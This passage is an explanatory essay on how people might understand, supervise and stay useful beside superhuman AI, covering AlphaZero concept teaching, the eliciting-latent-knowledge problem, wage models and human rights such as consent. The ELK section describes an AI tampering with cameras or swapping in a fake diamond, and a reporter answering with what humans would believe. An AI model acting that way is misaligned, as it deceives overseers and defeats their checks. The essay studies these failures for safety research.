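The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether explaining a discovery gets much harder, compared with making it, as AI improves. Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, has returned to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their inner workings. In *Returning to ARC*, he hopes that explaining an interesting behaviour is not much harder than finding it. He reasons that mathematicians have found and reliably explained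 thousands of surprising patterns by hand, so perhaps the automatic training that produces complex behaviour in networks could also produce explanations of it. He puts the chance of this at less than 50-50.

Even if he is right, people might not understand the explanations, because ARC wants them mainly for predicting and training AI. Researchers could get more direct evidence by trying to teach people ideas that an AI uses and people don't, and recording how long it takes. If they repeated this with better and better systems, they could see whether the lessons were getting longer or starting to fail.

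### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from its network. This suggests that people and machines can arrive at some of the same ideas independently. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then searched the network for ideas that people don't have.

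They represented each concept as a vector, a list of weights on the numbers inside the network. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues looked for the simplest vector that scored its preferred sequence at least as high as a worse one at every step:

Minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *v* is the concept, *zₜ⁺* is the network's internal state at step *t* of the preferred sequence, and *zₜ⁻* is its state at the same step of the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights in *v*, favours concepts that involve only a few of the numbers in the network's state. For concepts AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

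Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To test each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving that concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones, which left fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

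Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

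| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing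 queens, but AlphaZero combined these ideas in a way that was new to the grandmaster.

This is encouraging evidence that experts can learn something from a superhuman machine's internal concepts. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves, though they think players this experienced are less likely to be affected this way. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

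The experiment doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The filters were designed to keep only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, and many of the discarded vectors may have represented nothing useful. Grandmasters also have a huge advantage over the resident, since they have spent their lives studying chess and already share a board and rules with the machine. A superintelligent AI's plan might involve things that nobody has studied.

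The grandmasters learned from examples, without a verbal explanation, so they might find it hard to teach the concepts to others. Schut and colleagues tried to describe some of the concepts in words but warn that their descriptions may not capture them fully. Digesting a proof also involves explaining it to others, and the lessons didn't test whether the grandmasters could explain what they had learned.

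Better play may also take a machine further from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that account for its stronger play. The deeper layers might still contain the concepts in a form the test missed. If they don't, translation will be hardest for the parts of a machine's thinking that people most need to learn about.

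### The diamond and the camera

A grandmaster can check a surprising move by playing it out, but in other subjects people may have to rely on what the AI tells them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem, known as ELK, of getting an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of traps and machinery. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't understand most of what the machinery does. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would like best.

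People will like a video of a safe diamond, but the AI could also produce that video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Those calculations therefore contain information that the diamond is gone, even though the owner can't see this. More cameras would make cheating harder, but a capable AI might find a plan that fools all of them.

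The owner could instead train another part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would provide the right answers in simple situations they fully understand, including some obvious attempts at tampering. They would hope that the reporter also answers truthfully in situations they don't understand.

The reporter might learn to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator can look for the diamond among those points and answer "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Or the reporter might become a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and answers with that.

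| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond and clumsily tapes a photograph of it over the lens | The thief taping up the photograph | No | No |
| The AI's plan replaces the diamond with a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

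People can label only the situations in the top two rows, where the two reporters give identical answers, so the training doesn't favor the translator. If people mislabel some situations, the simulator will score better because it copies their mistakes.

This difficulty is separate from Conitzer's, because the owner knows what it means for a diamond to be in a room. Similarly, the resident might ask plainly whether her water will be safe and get the answer she would have believed anyway. Asking people about results, which would have helped the ants, works only if the AI reports those results honestly.

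Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make the two reporters give different answers during training. A person could secretly tamper with the vault to fool other people and label the result truthfully. But the reporter could still do well by simulating a more careful human who checks for every trick a person might think of. AI assistants could also teach people more science so they could label harder cases. But the reporter could then simulate a better-educated human, and would still miss tampering based on physics that nobody had learned.

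The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which came from a contest the center ran. The proposal compares two situations that look identical on camera, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator would give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers change. But a reporter's answer could change for some other reason, such as a difference in the predictor's calculations that has nothing to do with the diamond.

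### What researchers have managed since

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards solving the problem or understanding why it was hard. The problem is still unsolved five years later, but experiments have shown that researchers can sometimes read a correct answer from inside a model that gives a wrong one.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The model's truthful answers distinguished true statements from false ones better than its untruthful answers did, and the best probe closed 89% of that gap. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%.

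That is a good result, but the researchers had built these models to make mistakes in a particular way and already knew the right answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that learn from easy questions or without any correct answers. When statements also differed in some way more conspicuous than truth, the methods often detected that difference instead. On a set of political claims, most of the methods were better at telling which side a claim favoured than whether it was true.

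The methods also performed poorly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be if dangerous behaviour were rare. Some assigned as much confidence to political value judgements as to mathematics, and one marked every liberal answer as correct. No method reliably handled all the difficulties. The tests used older, fairly small models and left out some promising methods. But even with better models, people may not notice when a method fails, because they need these methods most when they don't know the right answers.

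*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality so that, once deployed, it can aim for what an ideal evaluator would want. This might work, but an ideal evaluator is outside the range of cases that people can check.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) once put more effort into detecting when an AI's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, which would catch a video of a fake diamond. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that work is now mostly on hold, and nobody has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC has moved on to analysing neural networks' calculations to predict how they will behave. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

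AI systems might solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) themselves, but people would find it hard to tell whether they had. A 2026 article on Anthropic's alignment blog still gives ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, and notes that on such tasks flawed human judgement could allow an automated researcher's mistakes to go unnoticed.

### Who should do the translating?

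A human translator knows what other people are likely to care about and can learn how a particular audience thinks. Translators make mistakes when they replace an unfamiliar idea with the nearest familiar one. They make such mistakes sincerely, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood. Even after lessons on AlphaZero's ideas, chess grandmasters still disagreed with it on more than half of the new puzzles. There would also be far too few translators if an AI had new ideas in hundreds of subjects every day.

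The AI itself is probably the best translator if it is honest, because it has direct access to its own calculations and knows human language well. Its mistakes come from its training, which may have taught it to give answers that people find believable. People can ask it for predictions they will be able to check, such as how many days the water will run brown during the work. A good record would be reassuring, but a human simulator, an AI that gives the answers people would believe, would also have a perfect record until it reached a case that people couldn't check.

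A chain of AIs could divide the gap into smaller steps. The most capable AI would explain its plan to a slightly less capable one, which would explain it to the next, and so on down to people. Each AI could also check the one above it more competently than a person could. Schut and colleagues used a very short version of this idea when they tested AlphaZero's concepts on a weaker program before showing them to people, although the weaker program didn't explain them.

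As in HCH, small errors would add up. If each link preserves the meaning of a message 97% of the time, and nobody corrects errors, ten links preserve it about 74% of the time and twenty links about 54%. Doubling the number of links would help only if the smaller steps made each link at least 98.5% reliable. If the AIs share a fault from similar training, they may also pass a mistake along without flagging it.

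Adding more AIs to the chain won't help if an idea has no human equivalent, because the last AI will still have to leave it out or teach people something new. Conitzer accepts that advanced AI could help, but expects an AI that is not yet superintelligent to be "similarly in the dark" about how things look to a superintelligence. The AIs lower in the chain might therefore misunderstand a superintelligence's plan before anyone tries to explain it to a person.

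A chain could also require too much computing power. Christiano and colleagues discuss related schemes in which AI assistants break up research into pieces small enough for people to check. Even if the assistants are honest, giving people all of an AI's knowledge might take much more computing power than training the AI did. For example, a program that predicts how a protein folds could take far less computing power to train than one that can explain why it folds that way. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much a real chain would need.

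For most advice, the AI should probably translate only the results of its plan, while separately trained AIs check its account and people test what they can. Human experts could focus on ideas that people want to understand for themselves or need to understand before approving a plan. A chain of AIs is worth trying when they can catch one another's mistakes, but adding AIs that only repeat the explanation would make it less reliable.

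The translator also has to interpret the person's answer. If the resident says "protect the park", the AI must decide what that means for options she has never heard of. She might care about the trees, the quiet or somewhere for her children to play, and a plan could preserve one of these while ruining the others. Before acting, the AI can catch some mistakes by telling her what it thinks her instruction would lead to. If it says the trees will stay but the playground will go, she can correct it without knowing the rest of the plan.

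## Would it pay to keep consulting people as AI improves?

Checking an instruction with the resident takes time that the AI could spend on something else. But even an AI that does everything better than people can gain by leaving them the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. These are the tasks where people would give up less other output than the AI would to produce the same result.

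Suppose an AI can make 100 analyses or 1,000 designs in an hour, while a person can make one analysis or two designs. To make one analysis, the AI must give up ten designs, while the person gives up only two. If the AI trades five designs for the person's analysis, the person finishes the hour with five designs instead of two, and the AI gives up five designs for the analysis instead of ten.

The AI gains little, though, because it can do the analysis itself in 36 seconds. The person's hour of work therefore saves it at most 1% of an hour, enough time to make ten designs. If explaining the task would take the AI a full minute, it should do the analysis itself.

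| Change in the AI | AI's output in an hour | Most the person's hour is worth | The same in AI time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 analyses or 1,000 designs | 10 designs | 36 seconds |
| Ten times faster at both | 1,000 analyses or 10,000 designs | 10 designs | 3.6 seconds |
| A hundred times faster at both | 10,000 analyses or 100,000 designs | 10 designs | 0.36 seconds |
| Ten times faster at analyses only | 1,000 analyses or 1,000 designs | 2 analyses | 7.2 seconds |

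In the last row, the person should switch to making designs, because the AI gives up a whole analysis for each design it makes, while the person gives up only half of one. The person will almost always have a comparative advantage in some task, so having one is less reassuring than it sounds. It shows which task to give the person, but not whether the pay would cover the cost of keeping and briefing them.

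The AI's owner may also be able to run more AI. If another hour of AI costs $50, the person's hour is worth at most 50 cents. The person also needs food, housing and energy. If the resources that support a person for an hour could run the AI for a minute instead, the AI would produce more than 16 designs, compared with the ten that the person's hour is worth at best. Britain's working horses were replaced in the same way, when their work became worth less than their feed.

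### Why people don't trade with ants

Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* applies the comparison between people and ants to trade. Ants could do a lot of useful work for people if they were willing, such as cleaning the inside of a pipe, reporting a leak or carrying glue to a crack. This contradicts the usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants, which is that ants have nothing worth paying for. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony might clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for around $5 a day in sugar. A human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

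On this view, people can't trade with ants because nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise them sugar for doing it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. If people could communicate with ants, even a simple deal would be valuable, such as agreeing not to poison them if they left the house. An AI could talk to people, so it could hire them without having to explain its most advanced ideas.

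One objection is that people communicate quite well with dogs and horses but still own them. Being able to follow instructions makes an animal useful, but doesn't give it any bargaining power. For example, a dog that stars in films can earn its trainer a fortune and receive only treats in return.

Communication may not be enough to make ants useful, either. A colony that understood English still couldn't tidy up after a wedding, because the job takes judgement and planning. Someone would have to break it into steps that ants could manage, which might take longer than sweeping the floor. Similarly, breaking a job into steps for people could take an AI longer than doing the job itself.

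An AI would also have to trust the people it hired. Suppose one worker in a hundred would sabotage a project and destroy an hour of the AI's work. The expected loss per worker is then 1% of an AI hour, which equals the most a person's hour was worth in the first example.

The ants in this argument also have an advantage that people might lose. They fit inside pipes, and people can't yet build cheap robots that do the same work. If people could, they would probably buy the robots and stop offering the ants sugar. The resident has a similar advantage while only she can see her tap, but a cheap sensor would end it. The comparison gives a decent reason to expect an AI to have odd jobs for people for a while, but very little reason to expect those jobs to last.

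### Are people ever the most efficient solution?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that doesn't care about people would have no lasting reason to keep them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that values symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and manufacture a lot of wheels, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into much more symmetrical things and build factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do. Even if its idea of symmetry required human beings, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources.

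Chickens are their example of an animal that people haven't managed to replace. Nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs, so people factory-farm chickens. Breeders have also produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. Companies are now trying to make beef without cows. Chickens get better treatment only when somebody with influence cares about the chickens themselves.

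Yudkowsky and Soares apply this argument to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which hoped that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would keep people around because they produce truths and are interesting. They reply that free, healthy people are not the most efficient source of truths, even of the kind that people tend to express. An AI that wanted only reports on the resident's water could replace her with a sensor. If it couldn't, it might keep her next to the tap instead of leaving her free.

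This argument is strong for an AI that can build almost anything and has no concern for people, but weaker for the period before that. During that period, the resident is worth consulting if asking her takes fewer resources than the alternatives the AI has at the time, even if her atoms could in principle be arranged into something more useful. Similarly, humans are much more intelligent than chickens but have found them useful for thousands of years, because it is hard to make an egg without one.

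### An AI that serves people

The argument from comparative advantage applies only if each side keeps what it owns. An AI with its own goals might do better by taking the resident's house and electricity than by trading with her, if nobody could stop it. Such an AI would count everything she consumes against the value of her advice, because it could use those resources itself.

An AI that serves people would provide food and housing for a human adviser whether or not it consulted her, so only the extra cost of asking would count against her advice. This makes consulting her easier to justify, but the AI would also have to consider the burden on her.

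Suppose the AI needs 20 seconds to brief her on an analysis that it could do itself in 36. Asking her saves 16 seconds of computing, worth about 22 cents at $50 an hour, but takes an hour of her time. An AI that cared only about designs would still ask if she were willing, but one that cared about her would probably leave her alone, unless she wanted the work or the decision was hers to make. So an AI that treats people well might consult them less often about technical matters than one that cares only about designs.

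### Wages when AI can do all the work

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn if AI could do every job. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo accepts that an AI therapist might lack a human touch, but assumes that enough computing power would make up for it.

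For each kind of work:

Work done = human labour + (computing power used ÷ α)

Here α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If α were infinite, only people could do the job. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every job and then settles at a fixed value.

The model separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Restrepo lists energy, science and decision-making as likely bottlenecks, while supplementary work might include hospitality and the arts. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, with or without people's help, but people may remain the only ones doing some supplementary jobs.

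This is consistent with comparative advantage, although that principle might seem to suggest that AI should specialise and leave the rest to people. Suppose every project needs one analysis and ten designs, and 100 people make 100 analyses an hour. One AI can make the 1,000 designs to go with them, so together they finish 100 projects an hour. If ten AIs all made designs, the total would still be 100 projects, because there would still be only 100 analyses. To finish more, the AIs have to make analyses as well.

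| Number of AIs | Projects an hour without people | Projects an hour with 100 people | Share due to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 550 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,050 | 0.1% |

The people add 50 projects an hour in every row. Each person's hour is worth half a project, which is what the AI time it saves would have produced. Restrepo finds the same pattern for the whole economy. When all work is a bottleneck, output approaches:

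Output = A × (computing power + the computing power needed to replace everyone's work)

A worker earns as much as the computing power needed to replace them would produce. Their pay stays above zero because computing power always has other uses, but it stops rising with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise AI would take over their jobs too.

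The same limit applied to the adviser whose opinion was worth no more than a $20 laboratory test. In Restrepo's model, every kind of work eventually has a substitute like that test. This includes scientific research, so an expert advising an AI on physics would earn only what the advice saved in computing costs. The model doesn't cover permission, which more computing power can't produce.

Some of Restrepo's results are encouraging. In the example, people without AI would need one hour for a project's analysis and five for its designs, so an hour of their work would be worth a sixth of a project. With AI, it is worth half a project, three times as much. Restrepo proves that if people and computing power are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much as they would without AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used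 to.

Still, output would barely fall if people stopped working. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers quit. But with 1,000 AIs in the example, losing all 100 people would cut output by a tenth of one percent.

### Doubts about the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, are much less confident that workers would gain. Growth might depend on scarce materials such as rare earth minerals, which more computing power can't replace. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AI would then have to compete with the rest of the economy for these materials, so its workers might not be able to live as before. AI might expand the supply of land and energy, but not necessarily fast enough.

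Thompson and colleagues also question the comparison with a world without automation, because today's workers already benefit from a lot of automation. They cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add, but if the owners of AI become rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules that determine who gets what.

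Restrepo's assumption that α settles down matters too. If the AIs in the example became ten times faster at analyses but no faster at designs, people should switch to designs. The value of an hour of their work would then fall from half a project to 0.18 of one, barely more than they could produce without AI. Restrepo expects such sudden losses if algorithms are the bottleneck for automation. If computing power is the bottleneck, wages should change gradually.

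The model assumes that AI can do everything, but a weaker assumption may be enough. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power could replace athletes, for example, but point out that AI would need to automate only enough work to keep output growing. People could then keep some jobs permanently but no longer take part in the decisions that drive the economy.

### How long might people and AI work together?

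The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent they tested scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

If the odds of success grew as fast over the next 13 months as they did over the last 13, the score would reach about 95% by the end of 2027. But two scores aren't enough to establish a trend, and the remaining projects may be harder. The latest score also depends heavily on one model, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than about 21% in the same comparison. The index tests AI working alone, so it doesn't measure how many failures a little human advice could have prevented. If a client's vague instructions caused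 some of them, asking the client one question might have prevented those.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

The 88% figure is good evidence that development wasn't yet fully automatic, but it is less useful for judging how much people contributed. Someone who spends a week redesigning a program and someone who spends ten seconds choosing between two options may both count as steering. Many of these people were also the AI's principals, so their instructions would matter even if the AI knew more about code.

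A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. AI can contribute a great deal to that while people still steer most of the changes, so his statement is not necessarily a reversal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

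Companies will have a stronger reason to stop consulting people as AI gets faster. Suppose a code change takes nine hours of AI work and one hour of a person's time. If the AI becomes nine times faster, the change takes two hours, and the person accounts for half of that. If it becomes nine times faster again, the person accounts for 90% of the time. Even if the person's advice is as good as before, it then has to be worth making the job take ten times as long.

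Computing costs could keep people in work for longer. Thompson and colleagues note that chip performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They cite a study that estimated that employing people for tasks computer vision could already do would stay cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Restrepo's figures also suggest that the world's computers have far less computing power than all human brains combined. They put the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By the lower estimate, computers would need about 80,000 times as much computing power in total to match the brains of eight billion people. But a brain's computing power is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a person at work, since a calculator needs almost no computing power to replace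 someone who does sums.

Better algorithms can also make up for expensive chips. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. In 2025 they gave ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, as an example of a problem that was still hard for AI. The best AI scored 16%, while the average person scored 62%. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

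For digital work with results that are easy to check, it's plausible that consulting people will stay useful for only a few more years. It may stay useful for longer where the AI needs a body, local facts or cooperation from people who don't trust it. But most of the evidence is about whether AI can finish a job alone, and a person's advice can stop being worth the delay before AI can do that, as it did in chess, or remain useful afterwards.

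### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

Some commentators expect a "cyborg era" of ten to twenty years in which people and AI both contribute to a wide range of work, provided that AI doesn't begin to improve itself very quickly. The optimists among them think people will keep a place until AI is so good that human help gets in the way, computing power is abundant, and nobody wants anything made by a person. Others think the era could end well before then, because a job may need only a few people and new tasks may go straight to AI. They expect unemployment to rise steadily in the second half of the era, and warn that the forecast assumes people stay in control of AI.

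This forecast would be too long if AI working alone outperformed teams of people and AI at most kinds of work by the early 2030s, and too short if people still improved the results across most of the economy in the late 2040s. High employment alone wouldn't show that people still improved the results, since they might have jobs for other reasons.

Other forecasts vary more widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and gives a better than even chance that, before 2029, a burst of AI progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts that chance at about 20% and gives a range for full automation centered on 2040. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, Kokotajlo's most specific prediction will have failed. Erdil's 2040 estimate is harder to refute because it is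 the middle of a range, but full automation by 2030 would count heavily against it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a slower change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argues that AI will affect the economy much as electricity did, with a long delay between invention and widespread use. He limits this claim to the period before any discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, but also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and recommends that people build skills that complement AI.

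The first claim is hard to refute because it makes an exception for a discontinuity, and any sudden change could count as one. The claim about milestones is easier to test. It would be wrong if a company announced an AI that could do a whole profession's work and most of that profession lost their jobs within a year or so. If companies took a decade to reorganise around the same AI, Narayanan would look right, and people could still be working beside systems that could do the work without them.

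How long people stay useful may also depend on what developers choose to build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much AI research aims at replacing workers, partly for economic reasons and partly because of the culture of computer science. They want more work on AI that makes teams of people more capable. Their proposal depends on the factual claim that such tools could deliver gains that full automation would not. If well-funded attempts to build these tools kept producing teams that did worse than the AI alone, as the average team did in past experiments, the economic case for them would fail.

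Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, make a similar proposal for AI research. They want developers to train AI to work with human researchers at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and to build benchmarks that measure how well it collaborates. They call this co-improvement and claim it would lead to superintelligence faster and more safely than letting AI improve itself alone.

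They argue that collaboration would speed up research because people and AI currently have different strengths. Major advances have taken researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends, and an AI that collaborated well could help them find the next one sooner. This is plausible for now, but they offer no experiment that compares the two approaches. They also expect AI to far surpass people on every measure in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with their vision of people as an always necessary part of research and decision-making. If they are right about the long run, people would eventually slow the research down.

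Keeping people involved could make research safer even if AI systems were the better researchers. Weston and Foerster think that people who take part at each step have more chances to notice when the work is going wrong and change its direction. To test this fairly, researchers could give a mixed team and an autonomous system the same computing power and time, then compare the quality of their discoveries and the number of dangerous faults that outside testers found. If the autonomous system discovered more and had no more faults, Weston and Foerster would be wrong about both speed and safety. If it discovered more but also had more faults, they would be wrong only about speed, and a company racing its rivals might still choose the autonomous system.

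## Which human roles do not depend on superior ability?

People's advice becomes less useful as AI gets better at finding answers without it, but people also hold roles that don't depend on superior ability. A resident can vote on a new water network because she is a citizen, and she can stop anyone digging up her garden because she owns it. A superintelligent AI could know more than she does about pipes and gardens without having either right.

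These roles exist because people decided to create them, so people could also abolish them.

| Role | What makes it human | Who could abolish it | Would AI progress alone end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The project or institution belongs to people | Owners and governments, by delegating | No |
| Consenting | The body, home or data is the person's own | Legislatures and courts, by allowing action without consent | No |
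| Voting | The law gives votes to citizens | Whoever can change the constitution | No |
| Judging | The law gives the office to a person | Legislatures, or parties who agree to an AI arbitrator | No, but it would strengthen the case for doing so |
| Bearing legal responsibility | People have money, freedom and a reputation to lose | Legislatures, by making AI systems legal persons | No |
| Work that customers want a human to do | Customers care who does it | Customers, by changing their minds | Partly, where they only wanted the better service |

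An AI that seized power could end all of them, but that would take an act as well as ability.

### Rights that nobody has to earn

In June 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that automating everything would be dangerous. They expected the human roles of "setting directions, making tradeoffs, applying judgment" to become more important, along with taste, care and responsibility, according to *Sam Altman Said Automating Everything Will Be ‘Dangerous’* (2026). Some of these roles are much less likely than others to be lost to a more capable AI. Judgement and taste are abilities, and an AI might come to have more of both. But if a town has to choose between cheap water and a park, the town has to make the decision itself for it to be the town's choice, however capable the AI is.

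Consent does not depend on superior ability either, because predicting that a resident would agree, even perfectly, does not mean she has agreed. But the right to refuse has limits. Governments can already take land for public works if they pay for it, and doctors can treat some patients who are too ill to decide. A better AI could add to the pressure to restrict this right further by showing exactly how much everyone else loses from each refusal.

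Voting is the clearest example of a role that people have tried to tie to ability. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, until federal law suspended the tests in 1965. Whoever sets such a test can choose who passes. That is a good reason to give people votes regardless of how well they would use them, and it applies equally when machines are better informed than voters.

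A vote could still lose much of its meaning. Kolt points out that AI can already draft legislation and even constitutions, and that some legal theories trace the legitimacy of institutions to their human origins. If an AI writes a bill, summarises it for legislators and answers voters' questions about it, people still pass the law, but it is harder to say how much of the law came from them.

Judging depends more on ability than voting does. Someone on trial wants a correct verdict, and a human judge who gets it wrong has failed at the job in a way that a voter can't. Still, people may want a judge who can show mercy and whom they can remove from office. A court could have an AI apply settled law while a person hears appeals and decides sentences. If the AI made far fewer errors, it would be hard to justify leaving the verdict to a person just because the law always has.

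Legal responsibility for AI agents is already a practical problem. Kolt describes a founder who tells AI agents to research a market, build a prototype and prepare a pitch, and then leaves them alone. One may break a website's terms of service, another may use somebody's patented design, and a third may mislead investors with its forecasts. The agents aren't legal persons, and a court may struggle to hold the founder liable for things the founder neither ordered nor knew about. A legislature could let AI systems own property and pay damages from it, as companies do. That would remove part of the human role without any AI becoming more capable.

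### Will customers keep asking for a person?

People might keep some work because of comparative advantage, if AI is more useful elsewhere, or because customers prefer a human. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed Americans about 940 occupations to test how far that preference depends on performance. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58% if AI could do the job better and more cheaply than a person. For about 12%, including caregiving, therapy and religious leadership, they thought automation was wrong however well the AI performed.

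Much of the resistance was therefore about quality, and better AI would remove that part. The survey also measured what people found acceptable, which can differ from what they would pay for. For example, many shoppers buy a shirt despite disapproving of how it was made.

Emotional support provides a cleaner test because researchers can hold the quality of the replies constant. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and co-authors, reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, but rated them lower if they suspected that the person had used AI to help.

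This is strong evidence that people value the human source, at least for sympathy, since better writing can't explain the difference. But the experiment also shows how an AI could take over the work by passing as a person. Musicians face the same risk. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by the streaming service Deezer, 97% failed to tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones, and 80% wanted clear labels. Demand for human musicians therefore depends on somebody enforcing honest labels.

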